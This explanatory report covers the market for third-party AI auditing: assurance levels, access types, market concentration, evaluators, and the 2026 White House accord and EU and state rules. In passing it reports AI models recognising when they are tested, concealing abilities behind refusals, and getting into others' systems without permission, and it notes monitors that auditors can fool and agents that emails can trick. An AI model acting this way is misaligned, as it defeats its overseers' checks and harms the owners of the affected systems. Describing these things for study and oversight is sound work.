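# The Market for Third-Party AI Auditing as Evaluation Becomes Automated

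## What third-party AI assurance is and how its market can be measured

Third-party AI assurance is the work of outside organisations that test AI systems, or check developers' claims about them, so that other people can rely on the results. Its best-known subjects are frontier developers, the companies building AI at or near the current limit of capability. The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that perhaps a few hundred people work full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety, most of them at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes.

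As software takes over more of the testing, routine assurance might become a cheap product that any supplier can deliver, while trust becomes concentrated in a few auditors. Whether that happens depends a good deal on the type of assurance activity, and people use the names of these activities loosely.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or resists doing. For example, before a developer releases a new model, an outside team might give it 40 hacking exercises and report that it solved 14.

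The developer then publishes a risk report, in which it states that the model fell below the company's own danger threshold for cyberattacks and that staff followed the release procedure. Another outside team reads the internal test logs, reruns a sample of the tests, interviews the people who approved the release, and announces whether the report is accurate. This is an audit, in which an outside party uses non-public information to verify a developer's claims and practices against a standard.

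Certification is a pass-or-fail statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. For example, a bank might ask for a certificate before letting its customers use the customer-service agent. A certifying body would check the agent against a published list of requirements, such as never revealing one customer's account to another, and then issue or refuse the certificate. Assurance is the umbrella term for all of this work.

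The boundaries are less clear in practice, since auditors often run their own evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, includes both evaluation and the review of evidence in its definition of a frontier AI audit. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood says he finds it odd that papers like this one combine the two. He separates generating facts, such as by testing a model for dangerous capabilities, from analysing evidence, such as by reviewing a company's risk report. He thinks the skills may be so different that it isn't obvious any organisation should do both. If he is right, evaluators and auditors may not compete with each other much, which matters for measuring the market.

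Policy documents also use "assessment" inconsistently. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, uses "third-party AI assessment" for everything from audits of particular uses to bodies that certify models against specific claims. A report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, leaves out auditing. A count of "assessments" across such sources will therefore combine different things.

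### Who buys, who relies and who pays

The buyer is usually the developer. The Frontier Model Forum says its members bring in outsiders for three reasons: to confirm the company's own tests, to try different methods on the same model, and to supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. Supplying expertise or staff is more like contract work than scrutiny of the developer.

The people who rely on an audit's results are mostly outside the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and they expect businesses and government agencies to rely on shared audits because few of them can examine a frontier model themselves. These groups seldom choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies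 or by vendors they selected.

Brundage and colleagues describe assessors' funding as a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. In an auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor; insurers or regulators could pay instead. Developers also control access to the next model, which assessors need as much as fees. They typically grant access under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and they can influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the assessor publishes it.

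People relying on an audit also have trouble judging its quality. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is often a credence good, because the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

A careful auditor who found nothing wrong at a well-run company and a careless auditor who missed a serious flaw may produce nearly the same report. It would take many audits to tell them apart by their track records. Suppose, hypothetically, that one developer in ten has a serious flaw, that the careful auditor catches 90% of flaws and the careless one 10%, and that one missed flaw in twenty causes visible harm within a year. If each auditor did 10,000 audits, 1,000 would be of flawed developers. The careful auditor would miss 100 flaws, 5 of which would cause visible harm within a year, while the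 careless auditor would miss 900, of which 45 would. The careless auditor would miss nine times as many flaws, but after a few dozen audits, probably neither would have had a public failure.

The problem is milder for a score on a public test, since anyone who can query the model can rerun the test. It is also milder for the developer, who at least sees what the auditors asked for and how long they stayed. An outsider, such as an insurer reading a published summary, has much less information.

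### What auditors can look at

One thing outsiders can ask is how much the auditor saw. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor sends inputs to the system and observes the outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also gets a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works).
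- **White-box access:** the auditor gets the full system, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and can fine-tune it, meaning train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor gets information about how the company built and deploys the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

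Black-, grey- and white-box access are increasing levels of access to the model itself, while outside-the-box access is a separate category that includes company records and interviews. In the hacking example, a black-box tester can ask the model to write an attack and see whether it does. If it refuses, a white-box tester can fine-tune it to check whether the refusals were hiding the ability. Neither tester learns how the company decided to release the model, because that requires outside-the-box access. An auditor with only outside-the-box access cannot test the model.

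*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a model is useful but consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. The two positions are compatible, because a rigorous audit can require more than the minimum access.

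Papers define access labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box information in their glossary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow it under black-box access. They also treat time as a separate part of access, and note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A list of what the auditor received, and for how long, is more informative than a black-box or grey-box label.

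### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL expresses how much confidence an audit justifies. It is not a safety grade, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale for access alone, AL1 to AL3.

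| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal information about one system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, plus safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
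| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, with authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses. AAL-1 is clearly feasible now. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the non-profit METR among the first examples, but concede that some other professions' rules would not class work at this level as an audit. Their date for AAL-2 has passed, but it depended on investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting company secrets, so its passing does not show that such audits are now routine. AAL-3 and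 AAL-4 were not feasible in January 2026, and the dates given for both depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers hold most of a market. The simplest measure is the four-firm share, the combined market share of the four largest suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) squares every supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares:

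HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from near 0, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one.

If four firms in a market hold 24% each and another four hold 1% each, the four-firm share is 96% and the HHI is 4 × 24² + 4 × 1² = 2,308. If one firm holds 93% and the other seven hold 1% each, the four-firm share is still 96%, but the HHI is 8,656. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so the HHI is much higher for a market with one near-monopolist than for one with four equal rivals.

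An HHI of 2,308 is high by the current US standard. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it wrote with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market is "highly concentrated" when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market of five equal firms (2,000) exceeds that threshold, but a market of six (1,667) does not. The agencies used the same threshold from 1982 until 2010. The 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500 and the 2023 guidelines returned it to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), so the example would not have counted as highly concentrated under the 2010 guidelines. Wohlleben (2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair whom President Trump appointed, decided to keep the 2023 guidelines.

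The agencies use these numbers to screen mergers, and presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. A merger between two of the 24% firms would raise it by 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152, while a merger between two of the 1% firms would raise it by only 2. Operating in a concentrated market is not itself a violation, and for AI assurance the 1,800 threshold is only a convenient benchmark.

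These calculations take the market shares as given, but most of the difficulty is in determining them. The result depends first on how the market is defined. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluation organisations often specialise by subject or method. Suppose the eight firms in the example divide the work into four equal specialisms, with one large and one small firm in each. A developer that needs a biology test cannot use the cyberattack specialist, so each specialism is its own market, split 96% to 4%, with an HHI of 9,232. The same eight firms could also be counted in a wider market that includes conventional security auditing, which is a mature business. If they made up a tenth of that market and 90 other firms held 1% each, the HHI would be about 113.

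The same market can also fall on either side of the threshold depending on what one counts. In the example, the HHI by revenue is 2,308. The HHI by client relationships could be lower, because a developer can hire several evaluators. If all eight firms worked for the same six developers, each would have an eighth of the relationships and the HHI would be 1,250. If one firm published half of all the test reports and the other seven split the rest evenly, the HHI by published tests would be about 2,857.

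None of these measures is clearly the right one for AI assurance. Revenue undercounts grant-funded non-profits, and most contracts are confidential. A client count treats a one-week test and a year-long audit as equal. Published tests are the easiest to find, but they leave out private work. The market is also small enough that a single contract can shift the shares. If developers bought 20 audits a year at similar prices, each would be 5% of the market. The US guidelines allow counting the significant competitors when shares are hard to measure, and that may often be the most honest option here.

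### The forecast in five premises

A single HHI for all AI assurance could also hide the change that the forecast describes, because the forecast expects routine testing and expert auditing to develop in different directions. It can be set out as a chain of five premises:

1. Automation makes routine tests cheap and interchangeable. Developers run automated evaluation suites, software that tests a model and scores the results with little human work, and the price falls towards the cost of one more run. Economists call this commoditisation.
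2. Some assurance cannot be standardised, so it still needs expert judgement.
3. Buyers cannot judge the quality of that expert part, and so they rely on the auditor's reputation.
4. Reputation gathers in a few auditors.
5. Concentration then brings capture, in which auditors bend their judgement towards the interests of those they depend on, or shared error, in which auditors who use the same tools and methods miss the same things.

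## Who evaluates AI systems in 2026

Routine testing and expert auditing already come, for the most part, from different organisations. Roughly four groups supply AI assurance in 2026:

| Group | Examples | What it supplies | Main source of money | Usual access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist evaluators of frontier models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour; some reviews of developers' risk reports | Donors, plus some payments from developers | Black-box, shortly before release; inside access for a few since 2026 |
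| Government institutes | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI); the US centre CAISI, lately renamed CAISSI | Tests before release, mostly of security risks | Taxpayers | Sometimes a model's written-out reasoning and internal documents |
| Benchmark publishers | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis, Arena | Public scores and rankings | Donors, customers or investors | Mostly the same as any user's |
| Assurance and certification firms | Schellman, UL Solutions, the Big Four accountants | Certificates and formal reports against a standard | The company under assessment | Company records within an agreed scope |

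### Specialist evaluators

The specialists mostly divide the work by type of risk. Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Irregular works on cybersecurity. FAR.AI and Gray Swan try to break models' safeguards. Transluce specialises by method, with an emphasis on white-box evaluation. METR has a broader remit. It measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports.

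Most of these organisations are non-profits, though Irregular and Gray Swan are companies. METR says donations fund it. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and Packard, and the UK's AISI. AI developers contribute in kind, with access to their models and tokens, the units in which they normally bill for use. FAR.AI has raised more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, but part of that pays for technical research and a larger programme of workshops rather than evaluation. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave.

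Until this year, nearly all of this group worked outside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which evaluators received the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. Some models also recognise when they are being tested.

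Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies METR's March 2026 assessment of Anthropic as the first case. METR examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. This is decent evidence that evaluators with inside access find problems that outside testing misses, although early assessments of this kind involved few evaluators, little time and a narrow range of activity.

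In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised wider access by embedding outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

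OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. MPR News (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the pledge. The term "embedded" therefore covers a range of arrangements, and METR's access may differ considerably from one developer to another.

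Even ordinary pre-release work varies. SecureBio says it tests versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and reasoning settings. It also publishes some reports independently of the developer, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An outsider can learn much more from such a report than from a paragraph in the developer's own document.

### Government institutes

The UK's AISI is probably the largest evaluator of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that the US centre has substantially fewer resources. Both bodies have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In some pilots, government institutes also received internal documents and models' written-out reasoning, which private evaluators rarely got at the time.

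These institutes don't charge developers, and they can draw on security expertise that a small non-profit would struggle to hire. They belong to a ten-member international network that runs joint testing exercises and includes the European Commission, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Few institutes publish much about individual tests, but Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute for sharing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings.

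Government testing is less separate from philanthropically funded testing than the table suggests. AISI helps to fund METR. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, reports that the UK and US institutes used benchmarks from its grant programme when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including LAB-Bench (biology research), Cybench (hacking) and METR's collection of tasks. The two governments and METR were therefore not fully independent checks on those models.

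### Benchmark publishers

Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Arena publish scores for AI models. Epoch designs and runs benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an index, and Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. All three evaluate models rather than audit them, and their work is the easiest to automate.

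Epoch AI is unusually open about its funding. Its funding page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026 alone. The other listed donations with stated amounts add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided roughly 96% of the total. Epoch also does contract work for companies whose models it scores. It lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and for OpenAI it lists the development of FrontierMath and a later audit of its data. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence over publishable work when it chooses partners.

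A score can also become something closer to a certificate. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, plans to condense its AILuminate safety test results into a risk label to help non-specialists with purchasing and corporate governance. The label would be a cheap, comparable product for business buyers, much as the forecast's first premise describes.

### Who runs the evaluations that developers report

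*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the best available count of who runs AI evaluations. The researchers examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests behind its release. They traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

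Developers ran 68% of those evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 run by outsiders. That is a little over two outside evaluations per system card, compared with nearly five internal ones. The study describes this outside layer as thin. The same evaluators recur across developers, and sometimes a developer helps fund an organisation that evaluates its models.

The study also tested whether funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, since names will recur in a small field whatever the funders do. If ten evaluators had two funders each, and there were only five funders in all, the average funder would support four evaluators even if the pairings were random. The study found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would explain. This does not by itself show whether any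 funder influenced a finding, which is a question of auditor capture.

The totals alone are not enough to calculate an HHI for the outside evaluations. If 20 organisations had run equal shares of the 166, the HHI would be 500. If four had run 20% each and ten had run 2% each, it would be 1,640, just under the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The descriptions "thin" and "recurs across developers" would fit the second case better, but they would also fit a market with an HHI well above the threshold.

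Even with a full count, such an HHI would cover only the evaluations that developers chose to report, and it would count each one equally regardless of length or price. It would also miss work by unnamed testers. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. The study's network has the same limitation, since it includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. With undisclosed work included, the market could be either more or less concentrated than it appears.

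The 68% figure is perhaps more informative than any HHI would be, because it suggests that an outside evaluator's main competitor is the developer's own staff. The two are close substitutes for finding out what a model can do, and the in-house team usually has more time and better access. Outside evaluators have an advantage when someone other than the developer needs to trust the results.

### How many people do this work

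Brundage and colleagues based their estimate of a few hundred full-time staff on public information about the main organisations: roughly 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo, over 100 technical staff at the UK's AISI, and a smaller operation of unstated size at the US centre. The three organisations with figures total about 136 to 170 people if AISI is counted as 100, so the US centre and the smaller evaluators would have to supply the rest.

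This estimate is rough and is presented as such. AISI's technical staff also do research, so the number of people testing a given model in a given week must be far lower. But the estimate also leaves out security consultants and academics who do some evaluation alongside other work, and it predates the commitments of autumn 2026. The order of magnitude is probably right. On these figures, AISI would employ more than half of the people at the three organisations, making a government body the leading supplier by headcount.

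### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

Private evaluators have begun to act a little like a profession. In December 2025 eight organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The other founding members were METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, the auditing institute AVERI, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. The Forum had grown to twelve members by late November 2026, according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026).

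The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from 4 December 2025. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it combines a standard with a checklist. Among its conditions:

- The evaluator gets enough access, time and resources for a thorough assessment.
- The evaluator, not the developer, decides on the methods.
- Pay does not depend on the findings.
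- The evaluator discloses possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and people with certain conflicts step aside.
- Reports state who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits applied to access and publication.

Most of these are contract terms. An evaluator could meet them all and still run a poor test, so compliance is better evidence of independence than of competence. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that even the independence rules have large gaps, such as an employment check that misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

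The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026, calls on frontier developers to give embedded evaluators the access of highly privileged employees, protect them from retaliation, and let them publish after a time-limited redaction process. It also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition that a large consulting firm moving into this work could find hard to meet. The letter also asks each developer to embed several organisations across different risks. This would spread client relationships more widely than using a single lead auditor, although the same few specialists might still appear at every company.

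### Where outside testing is missing

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented relationships with outside evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta, Mistral and xAI have engaged with outside evaluators less consistently. A developer can also appear in the benchmark tables without anyone having examined its practices. For example, xAI had Epoch evaluate models in 2025.

China is the larger gap because its companies build many advanced models. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, although a risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, does mention outside auditing. Foreign evaluators would face practical obstacles because Chinese law restricts the export of important data, American rules can block some transactions in AI technology, and both countries are reluctant to let people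 from a rival country examine their leading models. Domestic evaluators would avoid most of these problems, but there is little sign that China has a comparable group of independent evaluators.

Capacity is scarce in poorer countries too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that all ran on temporary resources such as research grants and credits from model providers. None documented a standing operation with its own computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Project funding can produce a good evaluation, but the team may be gone when the next model is released.

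### The much larger commercial market

Outside the frontier tier, AI assurance is already a sizeable business. A UK government survey published in 2024 counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance products or services in Britain, 84 of them specialists. The 524 firms employed about 12,600 people and contributed roughly £1 billion to the economy in gross value added. If the "few hundred" people working for dedicated frontier evaluators worldwide number 300, the British market alone employs about 40 times as many.

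The two figures measure different things. The survey includes consultancies and software suppliers that may offer assurance as one service among many. Their typical customer wants to show that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly or that a chatbot meets a bank's requirements, and doesn't need an evaluator who can judge whether a new model could help build a biological weapon. But the comparison shows that businesses will pay for assurance when they have a customer or regulator to satisfy.

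The large firms in this market started in older kinds of auditing, testing and certification. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, now provides accredited AI assurance. UL Solutions grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, which built its business on product-safety certificates that manufacturers chose to buy. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) dominate the auditing of large companies' accounts. Brundage and colleagues include accounting and security-testing firms among those that could supply frontier audits, perhaps in partnership with specialists. They point out that developers already hire conventional security auditors for standard reports such as SOC 2, but checks on AI-specific problems, such as protecting a model's weights, are much less developed.

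In an article on who audits the AI auditors, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, saw a "giant loophole" in the White House accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The accord is a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 in which six AI companies promised outside audits, among other things. Desai has an obvious interest, since Schellman sells accredited assurance, but her article is still a sign that established firms see frontier auditing as a market worth competing for.

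### Hard to enter, or short of paying customers?

The tier may have only a few hundred people because frontier evaluation is hard to enter, since it takes rare skills and a developer's permission, or because the work has had too few paying customers to support more suppliers. New demand would mostly enrich the incumbents in the first case and draw in competitors in the second.

There is good evidence that demand was weak. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how outside evaluation has typically happened only when a frontier company invited or commissioned it. A handful of companies therefore controlled the number of engagements. Donors have even paid for work that a regulator wanted, which suggests that the market had little ordinary revenue. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, gave Apart Research $200,000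 for a six-month effort to evaluate manipulation by AI models for the EU's AI Office, and it supports similar work by FAR.AI.

More evaluators also entered the market once developers started asking for them. Within about ten weeks of the September pledges, Accenture and Goodfire had joined the established ones. Brundage and colleagues had expected something like this at the lower levels of assurance, where they thought existing talent could likely provide broad coverage. But they thought nobody could immediately meet universal demand for the highest levels.

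Some evidence suggests barriers to entry, though. The field had some money, since donors had already given tens of millions of dollars to organisations such as Epoch and FAR.AI, although much of it went to research and benchmarks. A newcomer with funding still needed a developer to grant it access, and when Anthropic and OpenAI did grant access, both chose METR.

Weak demand probably explains most of why the tier stayed so small until late 2026. Skills and access seem to matter more for who gets the new contracts. A few months of announcements is a small sample, and neither company's list shows how the work or the fees are divided. If firms like Accenture are leading whole audits by the end of 2027, the barriers were lower than they look now. If they mainly supply staff while METR and a few others sign the conclusions, the forecast's fourth premise will look stronger.

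## Laws and pledges that create demand for AI auditors

Until autumn 2026, frontier developers could generally choose whether to commission an outside audit. On 29 September, six companies promised President Trump that each would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

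The document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the title does not refer only to hypothetical future systems.

### What the six companies promised

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

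1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
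4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

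The phrase "operating as intended" limits what an auditor has to check. If a developer intends its monitoring software to review 5% of what its AI agents do, an auditor who confirms that the software reviews 5% has done what the accord requires, and has no obligation to ask whether 5% is enough. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose, since a company could hire someone to test a model's behaviour without anyone reading the company's internal records.

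The accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
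| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The order is slightly odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. Stan notes that the companies set no date for completing the audits, so the board committee can also hold its first review before any audit is finished.

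### What the accord leaves open

The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai is right to complain that this loophole could let two developers keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The White House statement on the deadlines is looser still. In the passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety", without the word "independent".

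Workable definitions of independence exist, but they differ. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, that a frontier developer owns or governs, or whose pay depends on their findings. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, could meet Anthropic's definition but not the Forum's. In December 2025, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. The partnership may well count as significant business, even though it probably provides a small part of Accenture's revenue and so hardly makes Accenture dependent on Anthropic.

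The promise is also hard to enforce. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, so for now the companies that buy the audits will also write the standards. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members and gave no details of its powers.

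Anthropic and OpenAI had already named evaluators by mid-November, so the December deadline matters most for the other four companies. The minimum spending would be small. If each of the six bought one audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, the total would be $1.8 million to $3.6 million based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, less than 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding. Six audits at AAL-2 would cost $6 million or more. The accord could still matter a great deal to the few organisations that win the work, but it would not support a large profession without much deeper audits or many more buyers.

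### State, federal and European duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, creates demand for AI auditors through disclosure requirements. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against those risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

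None of this requires the developer to commission an audit. A company could report that outsiders had little involvement, though doing so would be embarrassing. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's approach.

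Another state could still have a large effect by requiring full audits, because frontier developers sell nationwide and a report prepared for one state's regulator would be useful elsewhere. But it is risky for auditors to hire staff based on state laws alone, because members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI rules.

Federal legislation is even less certain. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal AI legislation. Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act therefore create no legal duty to buy an audit. At most, a developer that expects one of them to pass might start looking for an auditor early.

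The European Union sets out a more specific duty in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding requirements in the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders run evaluations in addition to their own. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security.

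A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searches early and fails to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

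The exception for a failed search is sensible in a field with a few hundred specialists, because a strict duty could push developers into hiring people who can't do the work. But it also weakens the incentive for new evaluators to enter the field. Under a strict duty, developers bid against one another for scarce evaluators, and the higher fees make it worthwhile to train more staff. The Code may instead let a developer go without an evaluator if it can't find one at an acceptable fee, depending largely on how the EU's AI Office treats a search that offers too little money or time.

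The EU duty also concerns evaluations rather than audits. An outside team could satisfy it by testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, without checking whether the developer follows its own release procedure. The duty and the accord cover different sets of companies too, since Meta signed the accord but declined to sign the Code when it appeared.

### Demand from customers and insurers

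Businesses that deploy AI agents have their own reasons to want assurance. For example, a hospital group's purchasing office can't test ten competing products that read patient emails and book appointments, but it can make a certificate a condition of the contract. A government agency can do the same in a public tender. The supplier then pays for an assessment that no law requires to avoid losing the sale.

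In conventional security, American companies that handle other firms' data already routinely buy a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on their controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. In 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards govern these examinations, announced a joint offering with AIUC, a start-up that develops standards and insurance for AI agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents.

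In the hospital example, a SOC 2 examination could show whether the supplier removes former employees' access to patient records, but it wouldn't normally show whether an email can trick the agent into forwarding those records to a stranger. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent's behaviour, including, according to Desai, retesting every quarter as the risks change.

With quarterly retesting, 500 suppliers that each certified one agent would need 2,000 rounds of testing a year, compared with six frontier audits if each signatory of the accord bought one. Auditors would not staff 2,000 rounds with rare experts if software could do most of the work. Demand from ordinary customers will therefore probably push auditors towards automated evaluation suites well before demand from frontier developers does.

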